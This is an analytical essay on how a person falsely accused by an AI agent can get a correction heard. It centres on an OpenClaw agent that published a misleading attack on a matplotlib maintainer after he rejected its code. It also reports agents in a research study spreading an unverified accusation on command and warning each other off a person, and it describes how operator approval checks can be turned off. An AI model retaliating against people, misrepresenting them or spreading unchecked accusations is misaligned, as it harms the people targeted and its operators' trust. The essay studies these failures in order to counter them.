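Shambaugh thought his reply had worked "for now", and added that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He put his success down to being unusually well prepared. He had worked out that the author was an AI agent, so he wasn't afraid that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had used similar tools and had been following OpenClaw's spread. He had also removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he posted under his own name. He had the time and skill to write for hours on the day he needed to.

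He was just as cautious a month later. In Weiss's (2026) interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he had "totally got lucky" because the agent's website identified it as an agent, its prose didn't sound human, and he had the technical background to understand what it could do. He expected the prose to become a much less useful clue as agents improve. He said the attack itself hadn't hurt him, but it bothered him that someone might read it and come away with the wrong opinion.

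Shambaugh's biggest advantage, which his list leaves out, was probably that he could present the attack as the first of its kind when journalists were eager for stories about OpenClaw. Newspapers have little reason to keep covering such attacks, so later targets may have to correct the record without their help. He also had a blog, a public pull request to point to, and a story that other programmers found interesting. Someone accused in a private sale or a tenancy dispute might have none of these.

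A commenter under Shambaugh's post about the operator described a less fortunate experience. They wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with their personal information to send them insults, and that they had deleted a social media page because answering so many was an absurd amount of work. The story is unconfirmed, but withdrawing is a natural response for someone without an audience, and it leaves the accusations unanswered. Researchers are also less likely to hear of such cases, so the attacks we know about are probably those where the target's reply did unusually well.

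### The Ars Technica affair

One of the first large outlets to cover the dispute made errors that also needed correcting. On Friday 13 February, the technology site *Ars Technica* published an article about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, some of which were invented. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one in which he supposedly warned that the line between "human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace. Shambaugh had never spoken to the site, and he pointed out the invented quotations on his blog.

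Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had tried to read his blog, which blocks AI tools, and had made up plausible quotations when it couldn't. The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, which Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* summarises. He was ill with Covid and working from bed. He tried an experimental AI tool that was meant to extract exact quotations, but it refused, which he believed was because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, mistook it for a direct quotation and didn't check it against the blog. If his account is right, Shambaugh's words reached the public distorted even though the chatbot had the full text of his reply.

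*Ars Technica* took the article down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says this happened two days after publication, while 404 Media says it happened on the Friday the article was published. Friday is more likely, because a commenter on Shambaugh's blog copied a notice from that afternoon in which a staff member said the site had pulled the story. Ars Technica explained the removal on Sunday in its *Editor's Note* (2026), which said an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards no longer worked there by the end of the month.

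This correction was fast, public and from the original source, but some readers still drew the wrong conclusion. Shambaugh worried that people who saw only that the story "did not meet our standards" would think the attack had never happened, and he wrote that this had already occurred. He asked the site to restore the full text and say exactly what was wrong with it. On Slashdot, several commenters concluded that *Ars Technica* had published an AI-generated article. Others pointed out that people had written it and that only the quotations came from an AI.

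One commenter defending the article even objected to calling the quotations "fake", because ChatGPT had summarised Shambaugh accurately. Even if the summary was accurate, the objection is unfair to readers, who take quotation marks to mean that the person used those words.

Deleting an article stops new people from reading it but doesn't reach those who already have. Someone who read it on Friday afternoon, before the site took it down, had little reason to come back on Sunday for the note. For two days, anyone who followed a link to it found an error page and could only guess why. The deletion also hurt Shambaugh, because the article had presented his side of the dispute to a large audience and was presumably mostly sound. In the formula, a correction wins people back from a false belief, but this one also seems to have led some people to give up a true one.

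Later retellings added new errors. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* opens with the claim that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign", which the operator denies and nobody has proved. Readers who went there to learn about the fake quotes could easily have come away believing this claim.

### What if the reader is an AI?

On the day he replied, Shambaugh wondered how another agent would react to the attack if it searched for his name. He imagined that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his application, and that it would find the post, sympathise "with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

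A chatbot that reads on people's behalf could greatly help or hinder a correction's reach, depending on which pages it can open and what it does with them. If 100 recruiters search for Shambaugh themselves, some will find the attack, some the reply and some both. If they all ask the same chatbot and it finds only the attack, none of them will hear his side unless they check. If it finds both and summarises them fairly, all of them will hear it.

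Some AI tools couldn't open Shambaugh's blog because it was set up to block them, and he spent part of a day trying unsuccessfully to turn the block off. He mentions no such block on GitHub, where the agent had published its attack. An AI tool might therefore have been able to read the accusation but not his answer, although it could have learned about the answer from news reports. Other websites block AI tools too. DiResta, who built an AI system to write Community Notes about the 2026 elections, says one lesson was that many websites "hate bots". Owners have good reasons to block software that copies their work, but doing so also hides their side of the story from anyone who relies on a chatbot.

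When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He took this as the companies' models regulating themselves. Two commenters suggested a more mundane explanation for Claude's refusals. People had posted the stop string that Wikipedia editors used on TomWikiAssist all over the agent's GitHub pages, so Claude stopped responding whenever it read the string. If the commenters are right, Claude's refusals are not evidence of how a chatbot would judge the dispute, and outsiders on either side can easily interfere with what a chatbot reads.

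Shambaugh's fear that a chatbot would side with a fellow AI covers two possibilities that need separate tests. A model might favour text because an AI wrote it, or it might favour fluent, well-organised text regardless of who wrote it. Researchers could give a model both the attack and the reply, swap the bylines, change the order, and have people and AI systems each write both sides. They could then add a notice that the agent had withdrawn its claims, and check whether the model's summary of Shambaugh mentioned the accusation, the withdrawal or both. The tests would need repeating with each new generation of models, and a chatbot that handled two complete documents well might still do badly with the fragments a search returned.

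There is better evidence that agents will pass on an accusation. After the main part of their two-week study, Shapira and colleagues tested this on Ash, one of their OpenClaw agents. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a man with the invented name Haman Harasha was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking the researchers about the urgent message. Ash would also have posted the warning on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, if its account hadn't been suspended for an unrelated reason.

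Ash believed its owner had given the order, so this was partly a failure to check who was giving the instructions. It doesn't show that an agent would spread an accusation it had merely come across. But nobody had to persuade Ash with evidence, and the people who wrote back asked whether the story was true, which Ash hadn't done.

Agents in the same study also shared warnings without being told to. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was manipulating them both, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from the researcher in future. The warning was sound, since the researcher was testing their defences, and Shapira and colleagues saw the exchange as a useful form of protection. But a false warning would work just as well, and the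 person it concerned might never learn why one agent after another had stopped cooperating.

Agreement between agents can also be mistaken for confirmation. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the email and congratulated each other on spotting the trick. They were right, but they had checked by asking the account that the email said was stolen. Because both relied on the same source, their agreement added no independent evidence. The same is true when two chatbots agree after reading the agent's blog.

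An agent searching Moltbook for information would find plenty of hostility. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the network's first weeks and judged 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labeled manipulative, the category where the classifier was least reliable, and people may have written or directed many of the posts. The study didn't count accusations against named individuals. Posts about identity and philosophy drew a disproportionate share of comments, and the story of an AI rejected for being an AI would fit well among them. Rathbun's operator said the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on.

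A correction would probably reach fewer agents than an accusation that spreads this way. Suppose every agent that receives the accusation passes it on, but only half of those that receive the correction pass that on. If the correction goes to everyone in the first round, it reaches half of the second round, a quarter of the third and an eighth of the fourth. OpenClaw agents also save notes to files for later use, so an agent that has recorded a warning about someone may keep acting on it after the original post is gone. Correcting the post wouldn't change the note, and the accused person would have no way of knowing the note existed.

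## What should a correction say, when, and from whom?

An accused person can decide what a reply says, who publishes it and when, but has little control over who sees it. Researchers have tested most of these choices, usually with invented news stories or common myths, but apparently never with an AI agent's account of a quarrel. In their experiments, the content of a correction mattered far more than its layout.

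### Denying an accusation or explaining what happened

*Displacing misinformation about events* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) reports the experiment most relevant to an accused person. In it, 1,000 Americans read short news items about the sudden resignation of a fictional state senator, Don Swensen. The first group read nothing about his reasons. The second read a hint that he was resigning because of a bribery investigation. The third read the hint, his denial and a letter in which prosecutors stated that they were not investigating him. The fourth read all of this and a different explanation, that Swensen was leaving to become president of a university and had kept quiet until his predecessor stepped down. The table compares the other three groups with the first.

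| What people read | Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6) | Belief that he broke the law (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 0.58 lower | 0.78 higher |
| Accusation and denial | 0.39 lower | 0.55 higher |
| Accusation, denial and another explanation | 0.08 higher | 0.06 higher |

The denial undid only about a third of the damage, even with a letter from prosecutors. Adding the other explanation appeared to undo all of it, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small remaining effect.

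The contrast is weaker in a second analysis, which weighted the answers to match the US population. The denial left opinion of Swensen 0.41 points lower and the explanation left it 0.20 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation still did better on whether he had broken the law. Becoming a university president is also flattering, which may have raised his ratings by itself. People who read the explanation still thought it "somewhat likely", on average, that he had resigned over an investigation. FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2026 replication but records no outcome.

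Shambaugh's explanation, that the project had reserved the task for newcomers, is of the same kind and also reflects rather well on him. It is harder to understand than Swensen's new job, though, because readers have to see why a project would leave an easy improvement undone. It also doesn't rule out the accusation, just as Swensen's new job doesn't prove that he has nothing to hide.

### How much detail helps?

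According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, refutations that explain why a claim is wrong generally work better than bare denials, and long refutations seem to work better than single sentences. Van der Linden and colleagues also concluded that corrections work best with a detailed reason, and that their tone and position on the page make little difference.

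*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, complicates this advice. Across 52 results from 6,878 people, more detailed corrections went with a larger fall in belief, but also with more belief left over. Both can rise together because the two measures use different comparison groups. Suppose a claim raises belief from 20 to 70 out of 100 and a short correction lowers it to 35. Belief falls by 35 points, and 15 are left over. If a more convincing claim raises belief from 20 to 90 and a detailed correction lowers it to 40, belief falls by 50 points, and 20 are left over. Both figures are higher only because the claim was more convincing. If researchers tend to write longer corrections for more convincing claims, the pattern would appear even if detail did no harm.

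Detail may also do some harm by making people think harder about the claim. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* argues that people who work out causes for a false claim, or imagine its consequences, may fix it more firmly in their minds. This fits another result in the meta-analysis, that more of the false belief survived if people had come up with reasons to support it. A reply that spends five paragraphs on the agent's theory of Shambaugh's psychology could have this effect.

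The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because the studies it compares differ in much besides detail. Both are compatible with the same advice, which is to describe what did happen in detail and keep the accusation short.

Detail also helps when an accusation is partly true, as the agent's was. In an experiment with 1,490 Germans, *Degrees of deception* (2023) found that partly false messages about COVID-19 were more persuasive than completely false ones and harder to correct. A correction that only says "this is false" doesn't tell readers which part to stop believing. Readers who check the accusation and find an accurate quotation in it may also stop trusting the correction.

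All these results probably overstate somewhat how well corrections work. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may be 60% less effective against real-world claims than against claims invented for an experiment.

### The truth sandwich

Putting the truth first in a correction makes no measurable difference. Many guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which states a fact, then the falsehood, then the fact again, on the theory that whatever comes first sets the frame. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) tested this format on 1,046 people with false claims about cancer. Corrections that began with the false claim and then gave the facts worked just as well, both immediately and two weeks later. *How to debunk misinformation?* (Kotz, Giese and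 König, 2023) also found that order had no effect, in tests where 4,906 Germans read articles about COVID vaccines and genetically modified food. Whether the headline was a statement or a question made no difference either.

Whether a correction states the fact or the myth first sometimes makes a small difference, but neither order is consistently better. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments. In the first, people read a correction saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and then estimated that percentage themselves. Their average estimate was 89% when the fact came first and 77% when the myth did, but the order made no difference to their other answers. In the fourth, 197 students read corrections of about 65 words and answered questions one or three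 weeks later, and putting the myth first worked slightly better.

A writer can therefore put the false claim before or after the correction, whichever is clearer, but should mention it. In *COVID-19 myth-busting*, people who had believed a myth changed their minds more, at least at first, when the correction restated the myth than when it gave only the fact. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* also supports mentioning the claim.

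These experiments used questions such as whether alcohol helps people sleep, where the myth and the fact are about the same thing. In the matplotlib dispute, the two sides also wanted readers to ask different questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether order matters more in disputes like that.

### Answering the claim or discrediting its source

The accused can give readers a reason to distrust the accuser instead of answering the accusation. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. In the first experiment, 292 Americans each read five invented news articles. In one article, a researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then either called the claim false, revealed that the drug's maker had secretly funded the researcher, or did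 both. Participants answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim.

| What people read | Reliance on the claim (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Claim, no answer | 6.87 |
| Claim, source discredited | 5.17 |
| Claim, answered directly | 4.62 |
| Claim, both | 4.17 |
| No claim | 4.11 |

Discrediting the source removed about 60% of the claim's influence, answering the claim removed about 80%, and doing both removed nearly all of it. The 60% figure may be slightly too high because every reply, including those that only discredited the source, also told people to disregard the claim.

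A second experiment with 564 people tested discrediting a source by exposing either a conflict of interest or a history of false claims. Both helped. Exposing past false claims worked slightly better against an individual (4.71, compared with 5.09 for the conflict of interest and 6.63 with no answer), but the two worked about equally well against a media outlet.

Earlier results are mixed. Ecker and colleagues describe one study in which attacking a scientist's honesty reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as answering them did, while attacking the scientist's competence had no effect. In another study they describe, discrediting anti-vaccine campaigners did not change people's beliefs about COVID-19.

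Pointing out the agent's conflict of interest would do little to discredit it, because its post was openly a complaint about being rejected. Calling it a bot would probably do little either, because AI labels only weakly affect persuasion. It is more promising to point out that the agent presented Shambaugh's measurement as its own result. Readers can see from this that its account is unreliable without settling whether a program can be dishonest. The agent's first version also broke the automated checks, but that reflects on its competence and by itself gives little reason to doubt what it wrote about Shambaugh.

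### The accused, a witness or the accuser

Readers have the most reason to doubt the person who has the most to say in reply. In an experiment reported in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023), 276 Americans read denials of claims they had never seen. Some denials came from speakers with an obvious interest. An athlete's agent denied that his client had been left out of a match because of a failed drug test, and a city spokesperson denied that a stadium had caused the city's deficit. Others gave little cause for suspicion, such as a police statement about a car crash.

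The less suspicious denials lowered belief in the claims. The self-interested ones had no effect on people's ratings, and people who read them mentioned the denied claim more often when answering in their own words than people who had read no denial. One participant reasoned that since officials were ruling out the arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena."

The stories differed in more than the speaker, so the speaker may not explain the whole result. Counting mentions of a drug test is also a biased measure. People who have read nothing about one hardly ever mention it, so the count can only go up. Still, readers aren't wrong to trust an interested party less than a policeman.

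A witness with direct knowledge should do better. For Shambaugh, that could be another maintainer who had seen the task set aside for beginners, although a colleague also has some stake in the project's reputation. A dated public record is better still, because it existed before the dispute. But a trustworthy speaker can't make up for a missing explanation. Swensen's denial came with a letter from prosecutors, who were about as good a witness as he could hope for, yet most of the damage remained.

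Based on Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, a correction may work best when it comes from the accuser, but the accused can only ask for one. The accused should ask the accuser to retract particular statements, because an accuser can apologize without withdrawing any accusation.

### Before, during or after

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to compare identical corrections delivered at different times. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, some just after rating it, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

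Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misjudged by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after a judgement works like feedback on a test answer, which people remember better than information they read before thinking about the question.

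This result is less clear for a falsely accused person, although it is often taken as proof that debunking beats warning. The 25.3% figure covers true headlines as well as false ones. Belief in the false headlines fell by 0.12 points on a four-point scale when tags came after the headlines and by 0.08 when tags appeared alongside them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage of tagging afterwards came from people learning to trust true headlines. Tags shown beforehand did not reliably reduce belief in false headlines.

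In the experiment, "after" also meant only a few seconds after. The results give Shambaugh no reason to wait a day, since longer delays tend to weaken corrections. The participants had just judged each headline, whereas someone scrolling past the agent's post may have formed no opinion, so a later correction may not surprise them.

### Warning people in advance

A one-word tag is a weak warning. Prebunking usually goes further by teaching people why a claim or technique is misleading before they encounter it. It can work, but the effect fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effect for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table shows the effects of two of the methods in standard deviations.

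| Method | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a misleading petition on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game that teaches the tricks of false news | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect |

Videos about emotional language could also remain effective for a month. How well people remembered the lesson best predicted how long the protection lasted, so reminders should help. But in the text experiment, people who read the lesson twice were not reliably better protected after 29 days than people who read it once.

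The text worked well partly because it addressed the exact petition readers were about to see. Nobody could have prepared readers of the matplotlib dispute this way, because nobody knew what the agent would write. They could only have received a general lesson, for example that an account of a quarrel may present guesses about motives as facts.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a general lesson on 749 American adults. They taught some participants 13 common persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and to fear, and reminded them that using one doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and a language model had written the false ones.

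The lesson widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on topics people found unfamiliar and by only 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in the true claims stayed the same, so the lesson didn't make people suspicious of everything. Almost everyone is unfamiliar with a stranger's quarrel over a charting library, so such a lesson may help most with posts like the agent's. The same lesson had a much larger effect on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model simulating survey respondents, whose gap grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. That is encouraging for people who rely on chatbots to read for them, but another older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true from false when it got the lesson without the reminder, because it began to doubt true claims.

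Most studies of prebunking don't test whether its effects last. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people, 35 of the studies measured effects only immediately afterwards. Even widespread prebunking may not change much. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled what would happen if every user of a social network saw a prebunking video. In the model, sharing fell by 1.6 reposts per user over a month, assuming the lesson lasted that long.

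An accused person can rarely arrange any of this in time. But a maintainer can give the full reason when closing a pull request, so that anyone who reads the closing message already has the explanation when an accusation arrives. This takes only two sentences, though no experiment has tested whether it works.

### Is it better to say nothing?

A reply might strengthen the belief it is meant to weaken, which psychologists call a backfire effect, or bring the accusation to people who would not otherwise have heard it.

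Corrections that repeat a false claim rarely backfire by strengthening belief in it. Researchers once worried that the repetition would make the claim familiar, and that people would later mistake familiarity for truth. The risk should be greatest for people who first encounter a claim in its correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that hardly anyone knew. Results varied between experiments but, overall, people who had seen only the corrections believed the false claims no more than people who had seen nothing. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier backfire effect with vaccine myths.

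Prike and colleagues found the same with news stories. People who read only a denial of the suspected cause mentioned that cause no more than people who had never heard of it, a comparison group that Connor Desai and Reimers did not include. Among other participants, who answered on rating scales, the denial lowered belief at first and made no difference a week later. So most people who learned of the agent's accusation from Shambaugh's reply probably thought no worse of him for it, unless they distrusted him.

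A more serious risk is that a correction spreads the accusation, and the Swensen figures give a rough idea of when that risk is worth taking. The denial raised the opinion of people who had read the accusation by 0.19 points. People who would otherwise never have heard of the matter end up 0.39 points lower after reading both the accusation and the denial than if they had read neither. A denial therefore has to reach about two people who already know the accusation for every person it introduces to it, or it does more harm than good. The explanation raised opinion by 0.66 points and left no detectable damage, so it does almost no harm when it reaches new readers.

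On the weighted figures, a denial has to reach nearly four existing readers for each new one, and an explanation has to reach about five existing readers for every eight new ones. These are estimates about a fictional politician, and real ratios could be quite different. But they suggest that someone who can offer only a denial has good reason to limit its audience, while someone with a real explanation can publish it widely.

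Staying silent can also hurt the accused. People who read the hint about Swensen without an answer had the worst opinion of him. Prike and colleagues accept that it can still be wise to leave a new claim alone, because answering may amplify its source and adopt its framing. If only a few dozen people have seen an accusation, the accused might answer it where it appeared and keep a longer reply ready in case it spreads. A reply can also quote the accusation and link to the full public discussion instead of the accuser's own page, so that readers can check the quotation and see both sides.

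### When there are too many claims to answer

Shambaugh blamed the agent's success partly on the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the idea that refuting nonsense takes far more work than producing it. He was thinking of readers, but the principle also applies to the person accused. Suppose a post makes 12 claims and each takes 20 minutes to check and document. Answering them all takes four hours, and an agent can publish 12 more in that time. Shambaugh also warned that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people.

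The accused can save time by answering the claim that the others depend on. Most of the agent's charges against Shambaugh (hypocrisy, gatekeeping, fear of being replaced) are plausible only if the closure had no ordinary reason, so explaining the reason weakens them all. Correcting the number of files the agent changed doesn't affect these charges.

Discrediting the source can also make readers less likely to believe its later claims. In the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, people rated how much they would believe new claims from the same person. The average was 5.86 out of 10 for someone whose record they knew nothing about and 4.10 for someone with a history of false claims. But readers would presumably discount the source's true statements too, and some of the agent's statements were true.

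Answering only some claims may affect how readers see the rest. Brashier and colleagues mention the "implied truth effect", in which people who see "false" tags on some stories assume that untagged ones are accurate. But in the last experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, students who had read only corrections of myths on a topic became more doubtful of true facts about it. It is hard to predict which effect would occur in a quarrel. Whoever replies can say that they are answering the main accusation and not conceding the others.

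Readers could ask a chatbot to check the agent's account. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations lowered false beliefs but left people no better at spotting falsehoods later, so readers would need help again with the agent's next post.

### Two sample corrections

The agent's comparison, "his 25% is fine, my 36% isn't" in short, is a good test because both numbers are real. Here is a weak answer of about 60 words, which Shambaugh might have written in a bad moment but did not:

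> It is completely false that I apply a double standard to speedups. I am not a hypocrite or a gatekeeper, and I have never felt threatened by anyone's code. I treat every contributor fairly, as anyone who knows me will confirm. The post comes from a badly made bot, and nobody should take a word of it seriously.

And here is a stronger one of about the same length, also invented, from another maintainer:

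> Scott closed the agent's pull request for a 36% speedup because we had reserved the task for people new to the project. He had found the speedup, measured the 36% himself and left the easy part for a beginner. The issue shows this, but the agent left it out of its log. The agent claims that Scott closed the request out of insecurity after getting his own 25% speedup merged.

The second version differs mainly in explaining why Shambaugh closed the pull request. The first leaves readers with only the agent's theory. The Swensen experiment suggests that explaining the closure matters more than anything else in the text.

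The weak version also denies too much. Anyone who looks up the two percentages will find that they exist, and may conclude that "completely false" is wrong. The strong version does not dispute the percentages and adds the missing fact about who measured the 36%.

The strong version restates the accusation once, briefly, so that readers know what it is correcting. The weak version brings in "gatekeeper" and "threatened", which don't appear in the comparison of speedups, and offers nothing to replace them. This invites readers to think of reasons someone might call him those things, and the 2017 meta-analysis links that kind of thinking to more lasting belief. The strong version opens with the falsehood, which advocates of the truth sandwich would dislike, but the experiments on order give no reason to rearrange it.

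The speakers differ because readers discount a person's testimony about their own good character. A fellow maintainer isn't neutral but can say what the project had decided, and readers can check the issue themselves without trusting either of them. If Shambaugh had to reply alone, he could use the strong version in the first person and lose only part of its advantage.

Both versions criticise the agent. "Badly made bot" attacks its competence, a kind of criticism that had no effect in the study of scientists, and readers who liked the post will see it only as an insult. The omission from the log is specific, easy to verify, and directly relevant to whether readers should trust the agent's story.

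The strong version leaves out that the maintainers later judged the speedup too fragile to merge, because readers who noticed that this judgment came after the closure might think Shambaugh was still looking for a reason.

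## What can platforms, operators and lawmakers do?

An accused person can write a good reply but can't control who reads it. Operators, websites and lawmakers have more control. They can keep an agent's account from appearing, show the other party's version to the same readers, or hold a person responsible for what the agent wrote. No one seems to have tested any of these measures on agents' own accounts of disputes, so we have to judge their value from how the software works and from experiments on other one-sided messages.

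### Approval before publication

If an agent needs its operator's approval before it acts and the operator refuses, there is nothing to correct. Some commercial products already work this way. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that stops before it creates, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The user can approve that one action, decline it, or choose "always allow", which turns off the check on that function for the rest of the session.

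OpenClaw, the software behind Rathbun, leaves more to the operator. The default instructions in its *AGENTS.md template* let an agent do anything the user asked for, including posting on the user's behalf, and require it to ask first only about public actions the user did not request. Another copy of the documentation, apparently older, requires the agent to ask before any email, tweet or public post.

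The difference matters in a case like Rathbun's. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so a post about a closed pull request was arguably something the user had asked for. The stricter wording would still have applied to the post, but an operator who tells the agent to stop asking largely removes that protection too.

Both versions are only text that the model may not follow. OpenClaw also has a check that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. According to *Exec approvals*, the software can compare each command the agent tries to run on the operator's machine with a list of approved commands. A command on the list runs at once. For any other command, the software can ask the operator, and if it can't reach one, it blocks the command by default. An operator can also turn off all the prompts, a setting the documentation calls "YOLO mode".

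This check covers an agent's commands, not the content of its posts. Rathbun published its blog through GitHub's command-line tool, which a coding agent needs constantly. Once an operator has approved that tool, the agent can post an attack on a maintainer as easily as a bug report, unless the operator also limits what the tool may do, for example by letting it read issues but not comment on them. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes a similar control called NemoClaw, which holds an OpenClaw agent's connection to any unlisted website until the operator responds. It would not hold connections to GitHub, which would be on any coding agent's list.

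To catch accounts like Rathbun's, software would have to check the outgoing text. It could hold any post that contains a person's name or username and show the operator the whole post. One developer, commenting under Shambaugh's post about the operator, wrote that in his own tool the attack would have waited as a "pending draft". He was advertising the tool, but the point is sound. The filter would miss phrases like "the maintainer who closed my request", which identify someone without a name. It would also hold harmless thanks and credits, but reviewing those would only take time.

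The time approval takes depends on what the operator has to approve. If an agent takes 200 outward actions a day and the operator spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes a day, and few people would keep that up. If the operator reads only posts about named people, and there are two a day as long as Rathbun's attack, it takes about 10 minutes. The agent may also have to wait overnight for an answer, which would be a serious problem for a bug fix but would harm nobody if the post is a complaint about a closed pull request.

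Shambaugh quotes an objection from Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security, who thinks that making OpenClaw safe defeats its purpose because "It's only useful when it's dangerous." That is a fair argument against requiring approval for everything an agent does, but a much weaker one against requiring it for posts about named people. Rathbun's job was to fix bugs in scientific software, which it could have done without writing about anyone's character.

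The larger problem is that approval prompts work worst with the operators who need them most. Rathbun's operator wrote that the blog let them read what the agent was doing instead of getting messages from it. Someone like that would probably have chosen "always allow" on the first day. A compulsory prompt would still have helped somewhat, because an operator who approves a post can't easily claim to have had no part in it.

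### Instructions and training

Operators can also tell an agent not to attack people. Rathbun's personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole, but Rathbun wrote the attack anyway. This one failure doesn't show that such instructions are useless, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevent. But the file also included an instruction not to stand down when right, and an agent that thinks it is right can see no conflict between the two.

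OpenClaw's standard *SOUL.md template* is milder than the file Rathbun's operator published. It encourages opinions but tells the agent to check before taking public actions nobody asked for, an instruction the operator's file lacks. OpenClaw's guide to writing these files gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, because rules like it make an agent bland. The guide adds that an agent's tone should suit the setting when it replies in public.

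A flat prohibition leaves an agent less room for interpretation. The Apache Software Foundation supports many open-source projects, and its *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, which isn't yet official guidance, suggests wording for the instruction files that such projects write for visiting agents. Under this wording, agents write drafts but never post or merge anything, and a named person does the publishing. The draft argues that telling an agent not to post stops it from posting, which telling a person to review its work doesn't do.

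An operator can prevent an agent from publishing without approval more reliably by restricting its access than by instructing it. The agent can have an account that saves drafts while the operator keeps the password for publishing. A project's instructions also cover only the project's own channels. Even if Matplotlib had adopted Apache's wording in full, it would have had no control over Rathbun's blog.

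Model developers could train their models not to write personal attacks, which would give some protection even when the operator is careless. Rathbun's file had no tricks for defeating such training, so better training might have helped. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so the protection would have been only as good as the least careful company's training. People can also retrain openly released models to remove such limits. A model that refused to criticise anyone by name would be useless to a tenant writing about a bad landlord. Developers could instead train models more narrowly, to stop presenting guesses about a private person's motives as fact. They could test this by rejecting an agent's work a few hundred times under different personality files, and publish how often it retaliated.

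### Showing the other side with the account

Once an agent's account of events is online, the laboratory evidence favours putting the other party's reply next to it. In the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, the case for merging had a 33-percentage-point advantage when people read it alone, which disappeared once they saw the missing arguments.

The second article was part of the task in that experiment, but website visitors can skip an attached reply. If the reply works as well as it did in the experiment, the advantage falls from 33 points to about 23 when 30% of visitors read it, and to about 7 when 80% do. A two-sentence reply at the top of the page should therefore reduce the advantage more than a link to a long one at the bottom, even if the long one is more convincing.

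A website could instead ask readers what the other side might say. In the experiment by Brenner and colleagues, asking students about the strength of the other side's arguments shrank their bias by about 60%. If that effect carried over to websites, asking every reader would work about as well as getting 60% of them to read a reply, and a site could do it before anyone had written a reply. But the students were guessing how other people would vote, and they had agreed to answer questions, whereas many web users would dismiss the question without thinking about it.

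The agent had no reason to attach Shambaugh's reply to its own blog, so someone else would have had to do it. GitHub was well placed to do so because it hosted both the blog and the pull request where he had explained himself. It could let a person named in a post add a short reply, and it wouldn't have to judge who was right. Forums where people share links could similarly show the full discussion beside the link.

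Showing both sides can mislead readers when one side is right, because a reply box helps the accused even if the accusation is true. If an agent published good evidence that a maintainer had stolen someone's code, a confident denial at the top of the page would make the matter look more doubtful than it was.

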